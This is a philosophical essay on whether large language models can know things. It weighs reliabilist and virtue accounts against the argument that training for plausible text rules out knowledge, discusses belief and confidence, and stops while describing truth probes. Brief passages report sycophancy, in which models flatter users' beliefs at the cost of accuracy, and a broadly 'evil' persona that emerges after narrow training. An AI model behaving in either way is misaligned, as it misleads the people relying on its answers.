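# Whether Language Models Can Know Things: Reliabilist and Virtue Accounts

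## What it takes to know, and how a language model is made

Whether a large language model can know anything is a question in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from an enormous body of text, to continue the text it is given. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They answer questions about history, medicine and mathematics, often correctly, and people commonly say that they "know" the answers. Some writers object that these systems were trained to produce plausible text rather than true text, so none of their output can express knowledge (the training argument). Two families of theory can be used to test this objection. Reliabilism ties knowledge to processes that usually yield truths, and virtue epistemology ties it to the competence or character of the knower. Philosophers developed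 both with people in mind, and occasionally animals such as frogs and dogs.

The question is what the model itself may know, which is separate from what people can learn by using it. For example, a person can learn the temperature from a thermometer even though the thermometer knows nothing.

### The conditions of knowledge

Epistemologists write the relevant kind of knowledge as "S knows that p", where S is the knower and p is a proposition, something true or false. For example, Susan knows that Alyssa is a musician. Knowing a person and knowing how to ride a bicycle are different kinds of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) lists the three conditions of the traditional analysis: p is true, S believes that p, and S is justified in believing that p.

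The truth condition is the least controversial. In 2016, many people felt sure that Hillary Clinton would win the American presidential election, and some may have said they knew it, but they couldn't have known it, since she lost.

Belief here means outright belief, which is closer to being sure than to thinking something fairly likely. Most philosophers accept that knowledge requires it, but Colin Radford offered a counterexample in 1966. Albert takes a quiz on English history. He thinks he doesn't know when Queen Elizabeth I died, so he writes down 1603 thinking it's a guess, and he is right. He also gets many other questions right when he thinks he is guessing. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date, because he must have learned it and not forgotten it, but doesn't believe it. Others reply that Albert has a tacit belief, or that he doesn't know the date.

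The third condition is meant to exclude luck. If William flips a coin and feels certain for no reason that it will land tails, and it does, his belief is true, but we wouldn't call it knowledge.

"Know" may also have a looser sense that requires only true belief. A teacher who wonders how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria will probably count the students who answer "Vienna". Epistemologists mostly set this sense aside, but it is close to the one many computer scientists use when they test models.

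The three conditions are not enough for knowledge in the stricter sense. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) showed this with an example in which Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his own pocket without realising it. He has good grounds for his belief, but it is true only by luck, because the grounds concern Jones's coins and its truth depends on Smith's. The argument assumes only that a person can have a justified belief in something false, and that justification carries over to whatever the person correctly deduces from it. Most epistemologists have since accepted that knowledge takes something more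 than, or other than, justified true belief, but they have not agreed on what.

### Internalism and externalism

Philosophers also disagree about what justification is. Internalists hold that it depends wholly on something inside the knower. In the most familiar version, the knower must be able to find the reasons by reflection. Externalists hold that the right connection to the truth can suffice, even if the knower can't describe it. According to process reliabilism, the standard example of externalism, a belief is justified if the process that formed it usually yields true beliefs. Albert, in the history quiz, can't cite any reasons, but his memory has a good record, and an externalist can give him credit for that (if he has the belief at all).

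Fred Dretske, an externalist, wanted an account on which a frog, a rat or his dog could know things. If an animal inherits a perfectly reliable way of forming beliefs and acts on those beliefs, what would it gain from also having a justification for thinking the mechanism reliable? "Who needs it, and why?" Dretske asked, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An internalist can answer that reliable detection is useful but still falls short of knowledge.

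Reliabilism is externalist, and so is much of virtue epistemology. Virtue reliabilists such as Ernest Sosa and John Greco count faculties like perception and memory as intellectual virtues, and the handbook chapter *Reliabilist Virtue Epistemology* (2018) classes their view as a form of externalism. Most of the exceptions are virtue responsibilists, such as Linda Zagzebski and Lorraine Code, who understand intellectual virtues as character traits like conscientiousness and open-mindedness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* describes their approach as broadly in line with internalist sympathies. Zagzebski's *Virtue epistemology* (2005) lists escape from the impasse between internalism and externalism among the advantages that proponents of virtue epistemology claim. Sosa's view is harder to classify, because he recognises a higher grade of knowledge, reflective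 knowledge, for which the knower must also competently assess their own reliability.

This division matters a lot when S is a language model. Researchers can count how often a model's answers are true, but it is hard to establish from outside whether the model has access to its own reasons, and the explanation it prints may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

### How a model is made

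A language model is a neural network, which consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. It operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for each token that could come next, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", after which "be" might get the highest probability.

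The weights start out useless for predicting the next token, and pretraining makes them good at it. The training program runs through text and code from the internet, often trillions of words. At each position it compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next, and it adjusts the weights so that this token would have received a higher probability. The usual penalty is −log P(actual token), which is about 0.1 if the model gave the token a probability of 90 per cent and about 4.6 if it gave it 1 per cent. The formula doesn't take into account whether the text is true, so where the text contains a falsehood, the penalty is lower for a model that predicts the falsehood.

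Pretraining yields a base model, which Millière and Buckner call "a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". It may continue a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Still, it has picked up many facts, or something like them. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) give a simplified account of how a network completes "Michael Jordan plays". The network turns each token into a long list of numbers (its activations) and revises the list layer by layer. A mechanism called attention copies information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". Later layers combine the two names into a representation of the man and retrieve an association with basketball from the weights. Attention then moves that association to the last position, where it raises the probability of "basketball".

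Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on selected pairs of prompts and good responses to teach it the form of a conversation. Then people rank alternative responses, and training shifts the weights towards the kind they ranked higher. The aims include helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, among other things. Raters tend to prefer true answers when they can distinguish them from false ones, but they can't always do so.

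Another kind of post-training, called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, uses tasks whose answers a program can check. The model makes many attempts at a mathematical problem or a piece of code. A checker compares each final answer with the known solution, or runs the code against a set of tests, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Correctness, or at least passing the check, is therefore part of the training signal, but only for tasks with a checker. A checker that checks only the final answer will also reward a bad argument that happens to reach the right answer.

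When someone asks the finished model a question, the network still produces only probabilities for the next token. A separate step draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until the answer is complete. The operator can instead have the program take the most probable token each time, which is called greedy decoding. When tokens are drawn at random, two runs on the same question can give different answers. Suppose a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia in nine runs out of ten and Sydney in the tenth. To decide whether it knows the capital, we first need to specify what the knower would be, such as the network alone or the network together with the step that draws tokens.

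### Which object might be the knower

One candidate is the set of weights. They hold whatever the model has learned, and they stay the same from one question to the next, so one can measure their record of success. Beckmann and Butlin report three reasons the philosopher David Chalmers gives for rejecting this candidate. A model in this sense is an abstract function, which need not exist anywhere in the world. It does not change during a conversation. And it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs fits it.

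Another candidate is one run of the model. Several philosophers define a run by the conversation rather than by the hardware, because a single conversation may pass from a server in New York to one in Texas, and each server handles many conversations at once. A run defined this way is called a virtual instance. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, goes further and ties the entity to the thread of the conversation, so on his view it can survive a switch from one model to another halfway through.

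Jonathan Birch objects that nothing in a run lasts long enough to be a subject, because only the transcript and the unchanged weights carry over from one token to the next. Beckmann and Butlin answer that attention carries forward much more than the transcript. In Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model from Meta, the computation at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 positions), each of which transmits 128 numbers. This is a good reply, but a second computer with the same weights and transcript could recompute all of those numbers, and Birch might say that this was his point. As a candidate for knowing things, the run has one clear advantage over the weights. If a user mentions her daughter's name, the run can use it ten messages later, although the weights never contain it.

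Another candidate for the believer is the trained assistant, the character that post-training produces. The same weights can generate a flat-earther's lines in a play and an assistant's reply correcting him, and it would be strange to credit both to one believer. Beckmann and Butlin take such personas seriously because researchers can find their basis inside the network. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can push a model into a broadly "evil" persona that also appears in unrelated conversations. Beckmann and Butlin defend two views that include personas alongside the virtual instance, and they accept that there may be no single correct answer.

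The last candidate is an assembled system, which connects the model to search, code execution, proof checkers or reviewers. The whole system may know things that the bare model, answering from its trained weights alone, does not.

Most measurements relevant to knowledge are of the trained assistant, which is one set of weights after post-training. Researchers question it in many separate runs. People also usually mean the trained assistant when they ask whether "the model" knows something.

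### Five definitions and a survey

Computer scientists have often used "know" in something like the teacher's sense. A common test gives a model a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __" and counts the fact as known if the model fills in "Berlin". But the same model may fill in "Hamburg" when the sentence reads "The city which is the capital of Germany is called __". To make this usage more precise, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models in *Defining Knowledge*. In these versions, a model "believes" a statement roughly when it gives that statement high confidence compared with the alternatives.

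| Name | A model knows p if | Philosopher cited |
|---|---|---|
| tb-knowledge | p is true, and the model believes p, believes all that follows from p, and believes nothing that conflicts with it | Crispin Sartwell |
| j-knowledge | p is true, the model believes p, and there is a justification, such as a sound rationale or a source in the training data | Robert Nozick |
| g-knowledge | p is in the model's "knowledge bank"; knowledge has no simpler parts | Timothy Williamson |
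| v-knowledge | p is true, the model believes p, and only truthfulness motivates the cause of the belief | Linda Zagzebski |
| p-knowledge | the model probably has true beliefs about p and about the relevant things that follow from p | J. L. Austin |

The list's attributions to philosophers need some caution, because justified true belief is not Nozick's theory. He is known for the condition that a person who knows p would not have believed p if it had been false. The list also omits process reliabilism, the theory under which a model would seem to qualify most easily as knowing something.

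Whether a model counts as knowing something can depend on the definition of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues asked a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals, that they have fur, that they lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. These answers cannot all be true, so the model lacks tb-knowledge that platypuses are mammals. It has p-knowledge, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right nearly all the time, and it has j-knowledge, because it could explain step by step why the platypus counts as a mammal. The tb-knowledge verdict seems too harsh, because plenty of people would give the same four answers, and few of us would conclude that those people don't know a platypus is a mammal.

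Of the 105 respondents to the survey in the same paper, about 53 called themselves philosophers and 38 computer scientists. They rated statements of the five definitions from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). The virtue definition did best, with 62 per cent of the philosophers and 57 per cent of the computer scientists giving it a 4 or a 5. For justified true belief, the figures were 47 and 57 per cent respectively. The "knowledge bank" did worst, and 84 per cent of the philosophers rejected it.

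Respondents then said whether language models know anything now, and whether they could in theory.

| Question | Group | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do models know now? | Philosophers | 11% | 54% |
| | Computer scientists | 34% | 31% |
| Could they in theory? | Philosophers | 24% | 33% |
| | Computer scientists | 55% | 21% |

The rest were undecided or found the question unclear, and on the theoretical question they were the largest group of philosophers, at about 43 per cent. Few respondents objected to non-human knowers as such: 22 per cent of the philosophers and 7 per cent of the computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know. (The question did not exclude animals, so a respondent could say yes with a dog in mind.)

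The groups were so small that the 11 per cent represents about six philosophers. The paper appeared in November 2024, so "now" means the models of that year at the latest, and the figures record what some interested people thought about them. A later survey of researchers, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), asked instead whether current systems are intelligent. About 71 per cent said they were not. Senior researchers were the most sceptical, at about 77 per cent, while about 56 per cent of students said the systems were intelligent. Language models ranked between ants and amoebas in the number of researchers who called them intelligent.

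## The argument that training for plausible text rules out knowledge

Many people who deny that language models know anything point to how developers train them. A model in pretraining gets a better score for predicting what people wrote, whether or not they wrote the truth, so a correct answer looks like a by-product. The strongest version of the training argument grants that models are often right, and it doesn't depend on any count of their mistakes:

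1. A true belief is knowledge only if something connects the believer to the truth, such as good evidence, a reliable process or a competence for getting things right.
2. A language model gets all its abilities from its training.
3. Its training selects only for plausible text, meaning text that resembles what people write or that they like to read.
4. Training that selects only for plausible text yields only an ability to produce plausible text.
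5. So when a model's answer is true, this is because the truth was also plausible, and nothing connects the model to the truth.
6. So a language model knows nothing.

According to the training argument, a language model is like an actor who has played a doctor on television for twenty years, under directors who corrected him only when a line sounded wrong. Much of what he says on screen is medically correct, because the scriptwriters consulted doctors, but few people would let him diagnose them. Still, he might have learned quite a lot of medicine in twenty years, even though his directors weren't checking for it.

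Most epistemologists would accept something like premise 1, and premise 2 is roughly true of the bare model, but premises 3 and 4 are questionable.

### Who holds it

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, argues that a language model recombines strings of words from its input texts, so truth and accuracy are "not relevant criteria" for its responses. Rehak adds that, strictly speaking, a model can't make mistakes, because the word sequences it learned from are simply as they are.

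Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, focus more on explanation. Abduction is reasoning from an effect to a likely cause, as when someone sees a wet lawn and infers that it rained. A model asked why a car won't start on a cold morning may suggest a weak battery or thick oil and then settle on the battery, much as a mechanic would. Floridi and colleagues hold that it does this by repeating the form of explanations in its training text, without testing any explanation. Likewise, they say, a model answers that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the Moon because that is the most common completion of the sentence. If developers trained a model only on astrology, its answers would be astrologically plausible. They accept that models "know" many facts in a statistical sense, but conclude that a model "knows nothing in the ordinary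 sense".

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) divide human judgment into seven stages and find a "fault line" between people and language models at each. They argue that people start from perception and social contact, parse situations, and draw on remembered experience, motives and causal models of the world. Language models start from text, split it into tokens, and have only statistical associations to draw on. Unlike models, people can also notice that they are unsure and withhold judgment, and they have something at stake when they judge. The paper uses the word "Epistemia" for the condition in which plausibility replaces evaluation. Its claim that this condition persists even when the answers are accurate makes it one of the purest versions of the argument.

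In a well-known version of this argument, the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth and therefore produces bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense. Their claim is more about a speaker's attitude than its abilities. Routledge (2025) sets out to rebut their argument in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*. Rehak would reject it because he thinks that talking nonsense carelessly takes motives and internal states that models lack.

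### What the pretraining loss favours

The defenders are right about the formula. Pretraining adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty, or loss, over all N positions in the training text:

L = −(1/N) Σ log P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

In a simple case, a text either asserts some statement p or denies it, and 90 per cent of the relevant texts assert it. If the model gives p a probability of q, its average loss is −0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q), measured in nats if the logarithms are natural.

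| Probability the model gives to p | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.47 |
| 0.999 | 0.69 |

If 90% of the texts assert p, the loss is lowest when the model gives that assertion a probability of exactly 0.9. A nearly certain prediction has as high a loss as a prediction of 0.5, even if p is true. So the model learns how often people assert p, which follows the truth only as far as the texts do.

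Now suppose that p is a common misconception, such as the idea that goldfish forget everything after three seconds, and that 90 per cent of the texts repeat it. The same arithmetic gives a loss of about 0.33 for a model that assigns the myth a probability of 0.9, and about 2.08 for one that assigns the truth 0.9. Further pretraining on these texts would push the more accurate model towards the myth.

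This is a simplification, though, because the model predicts each token from everything before it. Suppose that biologists wrote the dissenting tenth of the texts, and that their style identifies them. A model that recognises the style can bring its loss close to zero by predicting the fact in biologists' texts and the myth everywhere else. To do this, it must learn what biologists say about goldfish and associate that claim with biologists. Training for low loss therefore favours learning who says what, which is a useful first step towards finding out what is true, but it doesn't favour giving the biologists' answer when a member of the public asks.

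In other cases, the likeliest continuation is usually the true one. For example, a model may have to continue the text "48,317 + 25,694 =". Most sums this long will not have appeared in its training text, so it has no frequencies to copy. But people who write out sums mostly get them right, so the best way to predict the next tokens is to add the numbers.

### From the objective to what a model learns

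Popular versions of the training argument often skip premise 4. *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever's (2025) book-length defence of AI minds, calls this shortcut the "just an X" fallacy. A writer points out that a model continues text and concludes that it *just* continues text. But a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, and nobody concludes that it is just linen and cotton and therefore worthless. A more careful writer could add that text prediction fully explains everything a model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that no one has shown this. They also argue that if "everything" includes understanding and answering questions, the writer has given up the scepticism, and if it doesn't, the writer has assumed the conclusion.

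I don't think the numbered argument commits this fallacy, since premise 4 is there to fill the gap.

The premise then needs separate support, and natural selection is a counterexample to the general pattern. Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and it favours true beliefs only when they help with that. If a process that selects only for X could produce only an ability to do X, people would be able to leave descendants but not to find things out.

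In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein develop the comparison between training and evolution. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and these states helped their ancestors catch more flies. According to one family of theories, the states represent such objects because of this history. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training works similarly, because it keeps the arrangements of weights that reduce prediction error. They don't think it matters that mutations are random while changes to weights are not, since both processes optimise for something.

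A sceptic has a better disanalogy. An animal that misjudges where the tiger is may die, so the world itself corrects the animal, whereas pretraining corrects a model only when its predictions differ from a text. Cappelen and Dever would answer that the people who wrote the texts were in contact with the world, so the model is indirectly in contact with it too. This answer works badly for goldfish unless most of the people writing about them are biologists. The comparison with evolution therefore refutes premise 4 as a general principle, but we can't use it to determine how much truth a given model has picked up.

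Whether training for plausible text rules out knowledge depends on what the training produces. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that representing the world could be an efficient way to predict text, as some grasp of physics would help in predicting a physics textbook. They cite a study by Neel Nanda and colleagues of a small network learning modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, on which 9 + 5 makes 2. The network first memorised its training examples, scoring 100 per cent on those and poorly on new ones. Much later in training it learned a general method, did well on new sums and lost the memorised answers. The same objective thus produced first a lookup table and then something close to arithmetic.

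Language models have passed a related test. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from Emily Bender and colleagues' phrase for systems that stitch words together by probability, without meaning. Zimmerman and colleagues described invented languages to several models, gave no examples of correct output, and chose rules that ran against the usual patterns of text. They ran each model 50 times per rule. For most rules, most of the models shifted towards what the rule required, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. The one base model tested showed weaker shifts. Surface plausibility still strongly influenced the models' output, and following an unfamiliar rule is not the same as tracking the truth. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model can learn only which words tend to go together.

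Quattrociocchi and colleagues would say that all of this is still a random walk on a graph, where tokens are the points, learned probabilities are the links, and an answer is a path. That description is accurate, but it fits any program that prints one token at a time with some probability, including one that consults an encyclopedia before choosing each word. They add that nothing inside a model separates true continuations from false ones. Researchers can test this claim by probing the model's activations.

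In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) explain more generally when an account of training can debunk a claim about a mind. The account has to compete with the explanation that appeals to the mind, and it has to be the better of the two. Often they don't compete, because "predict the next token" is a general description that covers many different tasks. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", for example, is a task in logic. A model might fail to learn logic from such examples, but the objective doesn't prevent it from learning. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the debunking works in some cases, such as when a model reports conscious experiences, since its training on people's reports of their own experiences plausibly explains the output completely.

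This makes the Neil Armstrong example look much weaker. A schoolchild also says "Neil Armstrong" because that is the name in the books, and we don't usually think this stops the child from knowing the answer. A child whose only books were about astrology would give astrological answers too. Most people know most of history from texts, so the example can't show that depending on texts rules out knowledge.

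Cappelen and Dever themselves point out that the child understood the books, whereas a model understands no English at the start of training. It therefore can't learn from the text that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia in the way a pupil could learn it from a teacher. They tentatively suggest a comparison with grammar instead. Long exposure to a language leaves people with a feeling that some sentences are grammatical and others aren't, and this feeling is evidence for them even if they can't state the rules. Perhaps a model's inclination to continue a sentence in one way is evidence for the model in a similar sense. An internalist will probably want more than an inclination, and a reliabilist will want to know how often the inclination is right.

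### Training on checked answers and on ratings

Premise 3, that training selects only for plausible text, is false of current systems. Developers now also train models on mathematical and coding problems, using a program to check the results. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, the expected reward equals the probability that the model answers correctly. If the training tasks included the goldfish question, with the right answer in the key, this training would push the probability of the true answer from 0.1, where pretraining had left it, towards 1. The reward would not depend on how many people believe the myth.

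Defenders of the argument have two replies. Floridi and colleagues note that GPT-5.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, is still a token-completion model, and that its "reasoning" consists of hidden tokens generated before its answer. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that training on human feedback only adjusts statistical tendencies. But both points are about how a model produces its answers, while premise 3 is about what training selects for. Someone could argue that no system that works by completing tokens can know anything, but that is a different argument, and it must explain why token completion rules out knowledge when the firing of neurons doesn't.

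A defender would do better to claim that models are trained mostly, rather than only, to produce plausible text. Checkers exist for only some subjects, and a model that has learned to get proofs and programs right may have learned nothing about getting history right. This worry is reasonable, but the weaker argument no longer shows that a model knows nothing. Its defender has to make the case subject by subject, and the case will be weakest in mathematics and programming.

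Training on human ratings is a more mixed case. In a common method, developers fit a score to raters' choices, so that if a share s of raters prefer answer A to answer B, A's score exceeds B's by log(s/(1 − s)). The true answer's score is then about 0.41 higher if 60 per cent of raters prefer it, and lower by the same amount if only 40 per cent do. Training moves the model towards whichever answer scores higher. A model pretrained on texts that are right 60 per cent of the time would give the true answer about 60 per cent of the time, but training on the score can raise that rate well above 60 per cent. It can do the same for a false answer if most raters prefer it.

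So ratings help where most raters can recognise the truth and care about it, and otherwise do harm. Floridi and colleagues describe one such harm, sycophancy, in which a model's answers fit the user's beliefs or preferences but are less accurate as a result. Users often prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and they have little reason to check an answer that agrees with them. Raters may also favour a confident guess over an admission of ignorance. In these cases premise 3 is close to the truth, because the training selects for text that people like to read.

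### Whether an indifferent speaker can know

A model might learn many truths and still produce its answers without regard to whether they are true. Critics call such answers bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. His bullshitter pays no attention to the truth, unlike a liar, who keeps track of it to lead people away from it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to tell the truth, and if it has some, its design suggests that it intends to sound like a person.

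Cappelen and Dever reply that having a concept of truth may not take much. On the deflationary theory, which is popular among philosophers, it takes little more than recognising that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and ChatGPT does this easily. They also think that training on text whose writers mostly aimed at the truth could give a model the same aim. One objection is that models produce too many falsehoods for this to be plausible. Cappelen and Dever answer that people are often irrational and biased too, and we still say that people aim at the truth.

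That last answer doesn't fully address the charge, because the charge doesn't depend on how many errors models make. Hicks and his co-authors expected models to be right more often than chance, since true sentences are more common than false ones in human writing. They also point out that good bullshit often contains some truth.

Routledge finds that earlier replies, by Fisher, Tigard, and Gunkel and Coghlan, are either incomplete or fail to meet the argument on its own terms. He argues that the charge has implausible implications, and he turns to philosophical theories of function to say what language models are for. One is Larry Wright's theory that a thing's function is, roughly, the effect that explains why it is there. If developers keep a version of a model because its answers are correct, giving correct answers is part of its function on this theory. Hicks and his co-authors could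 reply that developers want correct answers only because correct answers are more convincing, which is how they explain a chatbot's use of a database. But when a program grades answers against a key, how convincing they are does not affect the score.

Even if the charge of bullshit is right, it doesn't follow that models know nothing. A politician who will say whatever goes down well may know that the unemployment figure he is quoting is correct. His indifference to the truth gives us a reason not to rely on his word, but it doesn't stop him from knowing. To conclude that models know nothing, a defender of the argument has to add, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues do, that a model, unlike the politician, has no beliefs behind its words. But *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin, 2026) reports evidence that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs, because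 an observer can infer a degree of belief from some of a model's answers and use it to predict others.

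## Whether models have beliefs, and what probes of their internal states show

Reliabilists and virtue epistemologists both assess beliefs. If a language model has no beliefs, neither theory has anything to assess, and the model knows nothing, however often it is right. Whether it has any depends partly on what a belief is. On the dispositional view, to believe something is to have a stable tendency to act, speak and reason as if it were true. On the representational view, a believer needs an internal state that represents the thing as true and guides behaviour. (Some philosophers would settle for a thinner notion, such as L. A. Paul's "instrumental belief".)

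### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

Dispositionalists hold that having a belief consists in having certain tendencies, whatever mechanism produces them. A woman who believes that the last train leaves at eleven, for example, will say so if asked, set off for the station at half past ten, and feel alarmed if she notices it is five to eleven. A language model can't walk to the station and may feel nothing, so a dispositionalist has to leave out bodily action and feeling when applying the view to models. A model then believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia if it says so however someone phrases the question, rarely contradicts it, and relies on it in other answers, such as directions to the Australian parliament. Philosophers who think feelings are essential to belief will call this a belief-like state at most.

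The tendencies have to be stable, and a model may have stable tendencies about some facts but not others. A model that completes one sentence about Germany's capital with "Berlin" and another with "Hamburg" has no stable tendency. Millière and Buckner report that Goldstein and Levinstein think models have robust internal representations but see this kind of instability as a reason to doubt that the representations amount to full beliefs. The objection may weaken as models improve, since Smolin and Bryan Wilder found that inferred beliefs generally predict a model's outputs better when the model is more capable.

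Cappelen and Dever offer a shorter argument. We reliably recognise when someone has answered a question, and we say without hesitation that ChatGPT has answered one. Answering makes sense only as the act of something with beliefs and intentions, so they conclude that if we are justified in saying that ChatGPT answers, we are justified in saying that it has beliefs and intentions. The first step is weak, because a talking clock also answers the question of what time it is, and nobody thinks the clock has beliefs. Cappelen and Dever could reply that the clock answers only in a manner of speaking, but a sceptic will say the same about ChatGPT.

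Belief is also closely connected with assertion. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' judgements reflect this. They took 200 simple propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", and made three sentences from each by adding "but that's okay", "but I don't believe that" or "but it isn't". Twelve models judged whether a speaker called Robin made sense in saying each sentence. Overall, the models accepted the harmless sentence most often, Moore's sentence less often and the contradiction least often, and people rank the three in the same order.

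The models accepted Moore's sentence more often when the situation changed, but generally not when its wording changed. In one version, a teacher asks Robin to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment, so Robin isn't asserting that the gate is closed. Acceptance of Moore's sentence then rose by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and 40 points when they didn't. For the harmless sentence, the rises were 6 and 15 points. The models were therefore responding to the difference between asserting a sentence and reading it out.

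Zheng and colleagues then looked at how the models reached these judgments. They asked each model what Robin would probably say in a given situation and, separately, what situation she was probably in, given what she said. If a model interprets Robin by reasoning about speakers, the two sets of answers should fit together, but often they didn't. In one situation, Robin has good engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. Most of the models answered that she would say it was unsafe and wouldn't utter Moore's sentence, yet when told that she had uttered it, they counted the skywalk situation as one she might be in. With reasoning switched on, such mismatches occurred in 27 to 58 per cent of the possible cases, depending on the model family. Some models also named Moore in more than 89 per cent of their reasoning traces. Zheng and colleagues conclude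 that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers.

This result weakens one argument for model beliefs, because a model can talk sensibly about belief by applying a rule it has read, which makes such talk poor evidence that the model has any beliefs. But the result doesn't show that models lack beliefs. The questions were all about Robin, so they didn't test whether a model avoids asserting things it doesn't itself believe. And a philosophy student who answered them by recalling a textbook would still have beliefs.

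### Degrees of confidence

Computer scientists often say that a model is, for example, 75 per cent confident in an answer. Philosophers call a degree of confidence a credence, and *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street 2024) defends three claims about credences in models. The semantic claim is that the scientists generally mean such statements literally. Many of them want models to be honest, and they recognise that a model could produce well-calibrated numbers just by imitating a well-calibrated person, so they must think the model has some real confidence that the numbers should match. The metaphysical claim is that models plausibly have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. The epistemic claim is that existing methods of measurement may be so poor that most statements about a model's credences are false even if it has them.

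Keeling and Street describe three ways to measure a model's confidence that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. Researchers can ask the model how confident it is. They can ask it a hundred times who directed the film and count how often it says "David Fincher". Or they can ask whether Fincher directed it, true or false, and look up the probability the model assigns to the token "True".

Millière and Buckner summarise Keeling and Street's objections to measuring a model's confidence by the number it reports, by how often it repeats an answer, or by the probability it gives a token. A reported number may change from one run to the next, because the program draws tokens at random. The count of repeated answers depends on settings the user controls. A model that names Canberra in nine runs out of ten will name it every time under greedy decoding, so its confidence seems to rise from 90 to 100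 per cent although nothing in the network has changed. Researchers could agree to draw tokens strictly according to the network's own probabilities, but then counting would only be a slow way of estimating those probabilities. A probability for the token "True" is about which word comes next. Treating it as confidence that Fincher directed the film requires a further argument, and Keeling and Street doubt that anyone has a good one.

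These are serious problems for anyone who wants to say a model is 75 per cent confident. They matter less for knowledge, which requires outright belief rather than a precise credence. We can be sure that a friend believes her name is Anna without knowing how to measure whether her credence is 0.99 or 0.9999.

### Belief as an internal state

Economists can compare a person's credences in P and Q by offering a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that nobody can pay a language model, and that it might not care about money if they could. But researchers can inspect and change any number inside a model, which they can't do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model for a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine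 what the model writes. They set out four conditions for calling such a state belief-like.

| Condition | What it requires | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about things on which the model should have true beliefs | It marks "Paris is in France" as false |
| Coherence | Its verdicts fit together and survive rephrasing | It marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as false |
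| Uniformity | Researchers can read it in the same way for different subjects | The method works for numbers but not for cities |
| Use | The model relies on it when producing text | Changing it makes no difference to the answers |

All four conditions come in degrees. The accuracy condition allows for some false beliefs, since people have them too. It comes from the problem of interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. An interpreter has to start by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether there are chairs in the room, and can only later discover that the speaker is wrong about something like monetary policy. Coherence has the advantage that researchers can test it without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer should be sure that it is either even or odd.

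Uniformity is harder to defend as a condition of belief. If a person's brain stored beliefs about numbers and beliefs about cities differently, we would still say that the person had both. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that the condition is pragmatic, because without it the model may track the truth piecemeal, but researchers have no general method for finding out what it believes. Uniformity therefore seems to be mostly a condition for discovering beliefs.

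The use criterion is closest to the dispositional view. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain rather than a newspaper. If researchers shift the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, and the model then recommends the newspaper, they have some evidence that the state was guiding the advice.

### How a truth probe works

Most researchers who look for such a state use a probe. The usual procedure has five steps:

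1. Collect statements that are clearly true or clearly false, such as "Riga is in Latvia" and "Riga is in Estonia".
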